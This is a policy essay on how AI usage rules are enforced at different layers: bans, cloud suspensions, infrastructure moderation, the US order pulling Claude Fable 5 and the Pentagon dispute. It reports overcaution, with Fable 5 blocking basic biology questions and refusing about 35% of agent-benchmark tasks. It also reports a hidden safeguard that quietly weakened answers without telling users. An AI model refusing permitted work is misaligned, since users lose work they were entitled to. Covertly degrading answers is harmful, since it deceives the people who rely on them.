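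The smallest mistake any layer can make is to refuse one answer, but a badly adjusted classifier makes that mistake for everyone at once. When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, some users found that it blocked basic biology questions and restricted more coding tasks, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. An appeal about one answer could not have fixed this, because Anthropic had to change the classifier. Users complained publicly instead, which can work but favors people with an audience, and Anthropic promised to work on distinguishing misuse from legitimate requests.

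### The answers that Fable 5 secretly weakened

At its launch on June 9, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that gave users no notice. It targeted requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the systems that train a model across many machines. The original system card, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes, said the safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective. Using Claude to build competing models already broke Anthropic's terms of service.

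Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the disclosure was one paragraph in a 319-page document. Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, or 3,000 requests in every 10 million. Most of these would presumably come from the small group of people who build AI systems.

Suppose a doctoral student asks why her training code is slow and gets a plausible fix that barely helps. She may spend a week looking for a fault in her own work. She can't appeal, because she doesn't know anyone made a decision about her. An open refusal would have prompted her to switch to another model, but now she may not. People who would never trigger the safeguard can also no longer assume that a poor answer is the model's best attempt.

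Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to losing access "in an under the table fashion". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepts that Anthropic may block cybersecurity and biology requests if it tells the user, even if the filters are frustratingly sensitive. It calls the hidden safeguard the damaging part.

Anthropic's defense, which Willison also reproduces, was that people can probe a safeguard they can see. An attacker who gets a notice after every blocked request can keep changing the wording until the notices stop. A hidden safeguard doesn't give him that signal, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives. This advantage is real, but it depends on deceiving everyone the safeguard catches, including people it catches by mistake, who are the most likely to report the mistakes if they know about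 them.

Anthropic apologized within about a day and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It changed the safeguard so that flagged requests visibly go to Claude Opus 4.8, as blocked cybersecurity and biology requests already did, and API users receive a reason for a refusal. Anthropic noted the revision in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, so the student may lose the stronger answer more often, though she will now know when it happens. The restriction remained, as Engadget noted in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*.

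A notice also has to reach a person. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in a test of long tasks for AI agents. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through, recording the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer. The evaluators found these entries, but a small business that uses an agent to write reports overnight might never look for them.

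### Eleven million bans

An account ban leaves a record, so a company can count its bans and reversals. Anthropic (2026) reported banning 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, almost eight times the number in the previous six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
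| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the latest period, Anthropic overturned about 42,000 bans, equal to about 0.4% of the number it imposed. The number of mistaken bans is probably higher, because people appealed only about 3.5% of bans. Some innocent people will have given up, and reviewers may have wrongly rejected other people's appeals. If unappealed bans were mistaken at the same rate as appealed bans were overturned, about 1.2 million accounts would have been banned by mistake. That estimate is probably too high, because someone who has done nothing wrong has more reason to appeal, and a reseller with hundreds of accounts may open more instead of appealing.

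The success rate of appeals more than tripled in the latest period. Anthropic may have banned people more carelessly, reviewed appeals more generously or begun to ban a different kind of account. The totals don't show which explanation is right. They aren't broken down by reason, product or country, and they don't show how many decisions software made alone or how long appeals took. Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.

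The three rows may not cover the same kinds of bans. In the text beside its total, Anthropic (2025) mentioned only breaches of its usage policy. Five months later, Anthropic (2026) also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions. Part of the increase could therefore come from bans on resellers who serve users in China, or on people who used Claude while traveling in an unsupported country.

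Bans also cost Anthropic money. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports that customers who broke its rules provided an estimated 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company has a financial reason to correct a mistaken ban on a large customer, but much less reason to spend a reviewer's time on someone who pays nothing.

OpenAI publishes less about bans. For the first half of 2026, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child sexual abuse material and 794 government requests for user data, but no worldwide total of bans, appeals or reversals. OpenAI does publish counts for the EU in the DSA's standard format, but they are hard to convert into a number of people. OpenAI records warnings as suspensions of service, and it counts each action separately when it takes several over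 one piece of content.

Neither company's headline figures include refusals, classifier blocks or switches to a weaker model, although these affect far more requests than bans do. Counting only bans can make enforcement look rarer than it is for users.

### Google Cloud's suspension of Railway

A mistaken refusal denies one person an answer, and a mistaken ban locks out one customer, but a cloud company's mistake can take down services for millions of people. On May 19, 2026, an automated action by Google Cloud wrongly suspended the main account of Railway, a company that runs other businesses' apps and databases. According to TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026), Railway has more than three million users with around 10 million services, APIs and databases.

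In *Incident Report*, Railway's account of the outage, Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write that Google restored access within about 20 minutes, but the outage lasted about eight hours. The suspension had stopped Railway's machines and cut off their disks and network connections, and each had to recover separately. The disks were ready after about an hour and a half, and the network about an hour and a half after that.

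The damage also spread beyond Google Cloud. Railway ran some customers' apps on AWS and on its own machines, and these kept working at first. But Railway's network looked up each app's location in a system hosted on Google Cloud. Other parts of the network kept temporary copies of these locations, and once the copies expired, visitors could no longer reach apps that were still running elsewhere. Khanduri and De Arkland accept responsibility for this design, and Railway is changing it. Railway's customers had no direct relationship with Google and could not retrieve their database backups, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). One business moved to Microsoft's cloud the next day.

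Railway says Google gave individual customers no warning. TechRadar reported that Google had seen a surge in abuse, especially cryptocurrency mining, and had warned affected users that it might lock them out. Both accounts could be true if the warnings did not reach every customer Google later suspended. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ published its article.

Railway's account was working again seven minutes after it filed an urgent ticket and contacted its account manager at Google, although one of its engineers complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage. Railway reportedly spends at least $10 million a year with Google. Smaller customers may have to use the ordinary appeal procedure. In 2024, Google said on a help page that a team member would review an appeal and usually reply within two business days. That meets the standard of human review, but a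 small company could be offline for 48 hours before anyone corrected the mistake.

An AI company that depends on one cloud account could lose service in the same way, although this suspension did not involve an AI usage rule. Google reversed its decision almost immediately, but Railway's customers still lost most of a working day. When a cutoff affects so many people, a warning and a human check beforehand would do more good than a fast appeal afterward.

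### Whether infrastructure firms should judge content

Google suspended Railway by mistake. Companies also deliberately cut customers off for what those customers publish, and people disagree about whether firms deep in the internet's infrastructure should ever do this.

EFF argues that essential infrastructure should be neutral about content except where the law requires otherwise. It says people eventually abuse any new method of censorship, and the least powerful often suffer most. Infrastructure firms are also poorly placed to judge harm and can seldom offer a transparent decision or an appeal to the users affected. In 2020, for example, Zoom overruled three universities' choice of speaker by refusing to host events with Leila Khaled, who had taken part in airplane hijackings about 50 years earlier.

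When Cloudflare dropped the harassment forum Kiwi Farms in September 2022, EFF treated content delivery networks as infrastructure that should stay neutral. It revised this position later that year because the forum had come back online using freely available software. EFF could then welcome Cloudflare's decision and still defend neutrality for services that a site cannot replace. The new position is more precise but hard to apply in advance because, as EFF acknowledges, whether a service is essential can depend on the customer's resources. A company may not discover that a small group could not replace its service until the group has disappeared.

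The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), which campaigns against antisemitism and extremism, wants Cloudflare to do much more. ADL's *Keeping the Lights On* found that Cloudflare was providing services to neo-Nazi sites, two Islamic State propaganda sites, and WatchPeopleDie, a forum for videos of real killings. ADL ties that forum's users to at least six attacks, which killed 12 people. One of those users was the Tumbler Ridge shooter, whose ChatGPT account OpenAI had banned.

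Cloudflare argues that most of its services only pass traffic through, so complaints should go to the web host that stores the content. ADL replies that Cloudflare keeps temporary copies of pages, and that extremist sites often choose foreign hosts that ignore complaints. ADL accepts that a narrower measure may suit a site with both harmful and harmless content, but wants sites devoted to celebrating violence cut off completely.

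The attackers' use of a forum does not prove that the forum caused the attacks or that cutting it off would have prevented them. Earlier cutoffs had mixed results. ADL's evidence about Cloudflare's procedures is stronger. Cloudflare's complaint form had no category for terrorism or violent extremism. Three of ADL's reports got no substantive response, and Cloudflare asked for more proof about the Islamic State sites, although their home pages prominently displayed the group's symbols. Cloudflare also acted against one neo-Nazi publisher and later restored its service. ADL sees this as inconsistency. The publisher could also have appealed successfully, but outsiders can't tell without published reasons. Cloudflare's transparency reports leave out most private complaints about its pass-through services.

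Cloudflare's principles support EFF's side, but it has repeatedly departed from them. In 2017 its chief executive, Matthew Prince, said he had dropped the neo-Nazi site Daily Stormer because he "woke up in a bad mood", and that nobody should have such power. In 2019, after a mass shooting, Cloudflare said it would keep serving the message board 8chan, then dropped it within hours. In 2022 Prince and a colleague wrote that ending security services for such sites "was not a power Cloudflare should hold". Days later, Cloudflare ended those services for Kiwi Farms, which it treated as an emergency.

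Cloudflare had reason to think people were in danger when it acted against Kiwi Farms, and a principle can have an exception for emergencies. Techdirt's *Further Thoughts On Cloudflare And Infrastructure Moderation* credits Cloudflare for publishing its reasoning, which few companies do, and argues that different layers need different rules. Few people would want a phone company to refuse service to anyone it considers bad. But the article also concedes that Cloudflare acted far too late, and that publishing its principles in the middle of the dispute made them look like an excuse. If a company invents exceptions under pressure, its customers can't predict whom it will drop next.

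Ruddock and Glaser (2022) argue in *Is A Tech Company Ever Neutral?* that continuing to serve a site is not neutral. Cloudflare had compared itself to a fire department, which does not let a house burn because the owner is immoral. They reply that a fire department is accountable to the public, whereas Cloudflare is accountable mainly to its customers and shareholders. Protecting a harassment forum also affects free speech, because harassment silences people.

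They add that cutting off extremists had not led companies to cut off marginalized groups. Cloudflare's refusal to serve Switter, a platform for sex workers, makes that less reassuring, though Cloudflare blamed a new law rather than its earlier decisions. EFF can accept that serving everyone is also a choice and still prefer it, because judging each customer requires expertise and procedures that a company serving everyone does not need.

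Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet policy expert, proposes a compromise in Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?*. Infrastructure companies would pay for a global "Infrastructure Appeals Panel" to review their content decisions, much as Meta's Oversight Board does for Facebook. Providers and users would write the panel's rules. If the panel reviewed refusals to act as well as cutoffs, both Switter and ADL could bring cases to it. ADL may have no comparable right under the DSA, because Article 20 covers online platforms and Cloudflare's pass-through services do not fit that definition well.

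Komaitis recognizes that the companies paying for the panel might choose friendly members, and that a panel without real authority could create "false accountability" that distracts lawmakers from the underlying problem. In an emergency like the one Cloudflare described, the panel would also usually be too slow to do more than review the decision afterward. Its members could judge a website by visiting it, but a similar panel for AI providers would need to read private conversations to review a banned account, and the provider might already have deleted them.

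## Concentrated power and government pressure

A customer who wrongly loses service can wait for an appeal more easily if another supplier will serve them in the meantime. At several layers of the AI stack, two or three large firms hold most of the market, so a customer wrongly cut off by one of them has few alternatives. This concentration also means that a government that wants to control who uses AI, or how, needs to pressure only a few companies.

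### How few firms hold each layer

The shares below for NVIDIA and for smartphones are common estimates. The rest come from the market researchers TrendForce and Synergy Research Group, the investment firm Menlo Ventures, and the US Justice Department's 2024 lawsuit against Visa.

| Layer | Largest firms | Approximate share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturing | TSMC | 70% of contract manufacturing revenue, mid-2025 |
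| AI chip design | NVIDIA | 80% or more of revenue, 2025 |
| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | Just over 60% of spending, late 2025 |
| Models sold through an API | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google | Nearly 90% of business spending, 2025 |
| App stores | Apple, Google | Nearly all smartphones outside China |
| Card payments | Visa | More than 60% of US debit transactions, 2024 |

These figures are a year or more old and measure different things. Synergy counts all cloud services, including those unrelated to AI. Menlo Ventures has invested in Anthropic. The table also understates concentration, because Google and Amazon each design chips, rent out computing power and develop models. Hugging Face leads in hosting open-weight models but has less power over users, because anyone can copy the files elsewhere before it removes them.

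When there are few suppliers, cutting off a customer is more effective, but a wrongful cutoff does more harm. Suppose each supplier independently refuses 90% of real offenders and mistakenly refuses 10% of innocent customers. With ten suppliers, an offender has a 65% chance of finding at least one that will serve them (1 − 0.9^10), while an innocent customer is almost never refused by all ten. With two suppliers, the offender's chance drops to 19%, but one innocent customer in 100 is refused by both. With one supplier, the offender's chance drops to 10%, but one innocent customer in ten has nowhere to go.

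Suppliers rarely decide independently whom to serve. If ten companies use the same blacklist or obey the same government order, an innocent customer they refuse is no better off than if there were only one supplier. Deliberate abuse is also easier when there are few suppliers, because an official who wants to shut out a critic has fewer companies to persuade.

### The order that switched off Fable 5

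In June 2026, the US government cut off all users' access to two AI models by sending one letter to their developer, Anthropic. Anthropic had released the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, and Amazon researchers had then reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Politico reported that the Trump administration asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, resisted (cited in Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

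The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. The Commerce Department immediately barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using either model. Anthropic could not check nationality as requests arrived, so it switched the models off for everyone. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available.

The government cited national security. According to *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details, but officials told the company they had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The officials feared that hostile users could reach the hacking abilities those safeguards were supposed to block.

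Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things but faced no export controls. It argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one such finding, no new advanced models could be released. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent and fair process set out in law.

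Some observers had little sympathy for Anthropic. Kahn quotes cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus as saying that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) found it contradictory for Anthropic to call a model uniquely dangerous and then say that a jailbreak of it revealed nothing special. The two claims are less contradictory than they look, because a model can have dangerous abilities that a particular jailbreak doesn't reach. Anthropic's later tests supported its claim that this jailbreak had reached only ordinary abilities.

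The government had a reason to act before those tests were complete. Three days after the release, officials could not be sure how far the bypass went, and a short suspension would have given them time to find out. But the order did not fit the danger well. It applied to foreign hospitals and banks as well as foreign hackers, and as written it would have left an American criminal with access. It also could not restrict the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which reproduced the same attack code in Anthropic's tests.

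### What changed before the order was lifted

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after Anthropic had pulled the models. Fable 5 returned to the public the next day.

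The main technical change was the new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If that account is accurate, the government's own experts thought Fable 5 was well protected even before the change.

Anthropic's relationship with the government changed more. The Commerce Department dropped its license requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic promised to:

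- give government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards before a broad release;
- tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- share its threat reports with the government before publishing them;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research.

Anthropic had already been letting the government test models for nearly two years, so some of this formalized existing practice. It described the security standard it hoped to develop with the government as voluntary. But Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying the government had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Having just lost its best product for 18 days, Anthropic may not feel free to refuse the government's next request.

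Outsiders disagreed about the government's motive. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, said he could not tell whether the government was waging legal warfare against Anthropic or being extremely cautious about national security. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court, which made retaliation plausible. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That suggests a wider concern about powerful models, although OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

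### Amazon's several roles

Amazon reported the flaw, but it was also Anthropic's largest investor. It sold Claude through Bedrock, supplied Anthropic with computing power and developed competing models. It later joined other partners in helping Anthropic draft a scale for rating jailbreaks.

These roles gave Amazon conflicting interests. The shutdown could help its own models compete, but it also interrupted Bedrock's sales and threatened the value of its investment. There is no public evidence that Amazon's researchers wanted the government to restrict the model, and a responsible partner should report flaws. Still, few companies have both the access to find such a flaw and the contacts to get the government's attention. When one of them is also an investor, supplier and competitor, customers have good reason to want an independent body to assess its findings.

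### Europe's reaction

European governments and companies that used the models through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders, lost access without notice. According to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026), the European Union opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could not restore access on its own. Britain asked for an exception and was told there was "zero chance". Days earlier, Anthropic had been discussing access to Mythos for the EU's cybersecurity agency.

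French leaders called for faster support for Mistral, France's leading AI developer. London-based Mishcon de Reya advised companies to identify which of their work depends on a single American model and decide what they would do if it disappeared. It noted that Britain had set up a £500 million fund for domestic AI but had no model that could compete with Fable 5.

A second American supplier would protect a London bank if Anthropic closed the bank's account by mistake, but perhaps not if the US government restricted all foreign access to advanced models. To guard against such a restriction, the bank needs a European model or an open-weight model on its own machines, even if it is weaker. An open-weight model from China would also work, though it could raise other security concerns.

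### The two uses that Anthropic refused the Pentagon

The US government has also objected when an AI company tried to restrict the government's own use of AI. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic allowed them some uses that its public usage policy restricts, such as offensive cyber operations, but its contracts prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

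Anthropic had set these two rules but could not detect a breach. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California calls the restrictions "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic supplied a special version of Claude, called Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms and could not see the military's prompts. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. The model could not change once installed, and Anthropic could not shut it down.

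In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing laws did not anticipate, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough.

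The Pentagon objected that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which news reports identified as the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

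On February 24 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon might designate it a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential.

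Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, giving some agencies up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply chain risk under two laws. The Justice Department later took a narrower position in court, saying that the designation under one of those laws would not stop contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. By then, more than 100 business customers had asked Anthropic what the measures meant for them.

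### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, and the courts reached opposite results.

| | Judge Rita Lin, San Francisco, August 27 | Appeals court, Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What counts as a risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
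| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Chance to respond | Anthropic should have had one beforehand | A chance afterward was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier, but found that it had gone much further to make an example of a critic. Michael wrote in a memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The government later worked with Anthropic on Mythos, which is also hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against doing business with Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US appeals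 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, held that the 2018 law covers more than the law Lin applied, but it did not say she had misread hers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but the 2018 law did not require a bad motive. Anthropic could not switch Claude off remotely, but it shaped how each new version would behave, and the military would eventually need new versions.

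The majority also had examples of the problem. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once prevented government users from completing tasks. In one case, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. A refusal during a battle could be much more serious. However, the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers tested every new version before using it, and the government conceded in Lin's case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

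Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover deception and subversion, not a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between accepting the Secretary's demands and being designated a security threat. By contrast, Joel Thayer, who had filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses.

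Thayer's concern justifies buying from another supplier, but it is a weaker reason to label the company a security risk, especially when the company had offered to help the Pentagon switch. The label makes it riskier for every AI company to refuse the Pentagon, including those that have never sold to the military but may want to. Because only a few developers can supply the best models, the Pentagon could get the whole market to drop a restriction by punishing one of them.

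On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed panel rulings that had favored the government in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

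### How OpenAI divided enforcement

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said it shared Anthropic's opposition to mass domestic surveillance and to AI directing autonomous weapons, but proposed to enforce those limits differently.

| | Anthropic's earlier arrangement | OpenAI's agreement, as announced in early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Prohibited the two uses, even where lawful | Allowed all lawful uses, with limits tied largely to existing law and military policy |
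| Model | A government version, with a monitor that could not block requests | OpenAI kept control of its safeguards, including refusals and classifiers |
| Hosting | Other companies' platforms, which Anthropic could not see into | Cloud only, not on devices in the field, with security-cleared OpenAI staff involved |

A few days later, OpenAI said it had added a clause against intentionally using its models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that collects Americans' data while targeting someone else.

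Anthropic's contract set a clearer rule but gave the company no way to check compliance. OpenAI accepted a looser contract in exchange for more technical control. In an internal memo later published by The Information, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just won a customer from him, but misuse can indeed be hard to detect. If an analyst asks a model to match names in two databases, the model may have no information about whose names they are or how the government got them. Cloud hosting prevents the model from running on a drone that has lost its connection, but a connected model could still help select targets.

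The agreement also weakens part of the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. Michael feared that Anthropic might interfere with Claude during a military operation. But OpenAI runs its own safeguards in the cloud, which gives it more opportunity to interrupt its model than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The Pentagon accepted that arrangement, which suggests it cared more about the contract's wording, or about Anthropic itself, than about whether a supplier could stop a model from working.

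### When officials press a supplier

Officials can also ask a supplier to drop a customer that the officials have no power to shut down. American courts distinguish persuasion, which is allowed, from coercion, which can violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wanted to close the adult section of Backpage, a classified advertising site. He had already sued a similar site, Craigslist, and lost. This time he wrote to Visa and Mastercard on official stationery, demanded that they stop serving Backpage, and hinted at legal trouble if they continued. Both dropped the site within days. In *Backpage v. Dart* (2015), a federal appeals court ordered Dart to stop. The judges held that he could criticize Backpage but could not use threats to cut off its income, and that his lack of authority to prosecute the card companies himself did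 not matter.

The order applied to Dart and did not require Visa or Mastercard to resume service to Backpage. The case also shows why some officials prefer this kind of pressure. Backpage carried advertisements for sex trafficking as well as lawful ones, and a prosecutor would have had to prove which were illegal, while a card company could refuse payments for all of them. The federal government seized the site in 2018, after a criminal investigation.

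The Supreme Court confirmed the principle in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). The National Rifle Association, a gun-rights group, alleged that New York's top financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers to stop working with it. It also alleged that she had told the insurance market Lloyd's she would overlook unrelated violations if it stopped insuring gun groups. All nine justices agreed that this would be unconstitutional if true. Courts consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing.

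Lin relied on *Vullo* in Anthropic's case to reject the argument that a contract dispute could not be about speech. *Vullo* is harder to apply when an official presses an AI company to remove a model. The company would have to show that the official wanted to suppress a viewpoint, and a concern about hacking would not show that.

It can also be difficult to prove that pressure caused a decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users blamed pressure from federal officials for the removal of their posts. The Supreme Court dismissed their claims because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the networks' own policies, had probably caused the removals. A banned AI user would have even less evidence, since the provider may give no detailed reason and outsiders cannot see its conversations with officials. If a private group applies the pressure, as Collective Shout did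 to the payment firms serving game shops, the First Amendment does not apply.

### Whether suppliers are liable for their users

Suppliers may also cut people off for fear of lawsuits. In *Cox v. Sony*, record companies sued the internet provider Cox for continuing to serve customers who shared music illegally. The companies had sent Cox more than 160,000 notices over two years, but Cox had permanently disconnected only 32 customers for copyright infringement. In 2019 a jury awarded them $1 billion. An appeals court later threw out that sum but still held Cox partly liable.

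The Supreme Court ruled for Cox in March 2026. It held that a company is not liable for copyright infringement just because it provides a general service and knows that some customers will misuse it. To be liable, the company must have intended the infringement, as shown by encouraging it or offering a service designed for it.

The earlier rulings gave internet providers a strong financial reason to disconnect people based on accusations alone. Disconnection can affect a whole household, or everyone in a hotel, even if only one person shared the music. The Supreme Court removed much of that financial pressure, but Cox can still disconnect people under its own terms.

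A compute provider resembles Cox in some ways, since it rents out machines for many purposes and usually cannot see what customers do with them. The comparison is weaker for a company whose own model generates the infringing text. *Cox* also concerns only copyright, so it does not protect a host from laws on sexual deepfakes or export controls. A service built to undress people in photographs would be a poor candidate for such protection anyway, because misuse is its purpose.

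### Can cutoffs silence someone completely?

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Can a Controversial User Really Get Kicked off the Internet?* argues that private companies could eventually exclude a person from the internet, and that the law should prevent it. The argument follows an invented user, Jane, as companies remove her at successively deeper layers:

1. Facebook bans Jane for a post that breaks its rules. She can join another site.
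2. Campaigners persuade other sites to reject her because of her views, even if she has not expressed them there. She can start her own site.
3. Web hosts refuse to serve her site. She can buy her own servers, if she has the money and skill.
4. Domain registrars, networks and the organizations that assign internet addresses refuse to deal with her. She has nothing left to replace them with, because the public internet has only one naming system and one address system.

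The article calls the last step "viewpoint foreclosure". Its best example is Parler. After Amazon dropped the social network, it got help from the Russian company DDoS-Guard, but went offline again when the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean revoked addresses that DDoS-Guard had been using. A researcher who opposed such sites had prompted the revocation.

However, Parler, the Daily Stormer and Kiwi Farms all came back, and the article acknowledges that companies do not yet routinely exclude people in this way. Different companies and countries control different parts of the internet, so a complete cutoff requires cooperation that campaigners have found hard to sustain.

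But a small organization could disappear at the third step because it cannot afford servers or staff to run them. For that organization, it makes little difference that a complete cutoff is nearly impossible for everyone else.

A legal duty to serve everyone could require a small hosting company to help a site whose members threaten its staff. EFF's neutrality principle covers only suppliers that a customer cannot replace, and a legal duty with the same limit would avoid much of this problem. The case for such a duty is stronger for providers of domain names and internet addresses than for ordinary hosts, which can refuse a customer without excluding them from the whole internet.

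Losing access to an AI model does not stop someone from speaking. A campaigner whom Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all reject can still write and publish, and can run an open-weight model on her own computer or a rented one without a registry's approval. She may be at a disadvantage if her opponents can use better models to research and write much faster. The size of that disadvantage depends on how far open models trail closed ones and whether she can get the chips to run them.

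## Choosing layers for a particular rule

A campaigner or fraudster who loses access to one AI model can usually find another. Whoever decides where to enforce a rule therefore has to consider what a blocked user will do next, as well as which firm can detect a breach. Six questions cover the decision, and they work best in order because the early answers eliminate some layers.

### Six questions

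1. *What evidence separates a breach from lawful use?* It may be in the words of a request, the user's identity, a pattern across many requests, or somewhere outside the AI service. A request for sexual images of a child is proof by itself. A request for a friendly email is not, even when a scammer sends it.
2. *Which layer holds that evidence?* A firm that could get it only by reading data it has promised not to read does not hold it. If no supplier has the evidence, a usage rule will do little, and the work falls to the police or to people who can protect the likely victims.
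3. *What is the narrowest sanction at that layer?* An enforcer should consider blocking an answer before closing an account, and closing an account before shutting down an application. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, a law firm's online edition of part of the EU's DSA, contains a similar principle. Orders should generally go to the provider that can act against the specific illegal item, so that lawful material stays available.
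4. *Where would a blocked user go?* If a reseller offers the same model that afternoon, the sanction mostly causes inconvenience. The choice is then to look for a supplier the user cannot replace or to accept a modest effect.
5. *Who corrects errors?* Somebody must be able to reverse a mistake before it has done most of its damage. The person harmed must be able to ask for this, even if they are not the enforcer's customer.
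6. *Who could misuse the power?* An official, a competitor or the enforcer itself might use it against someone who has broken no rule. One test is whether the arrangement would still be acceptable if a government or executive the decision-maker distrusts took it over.

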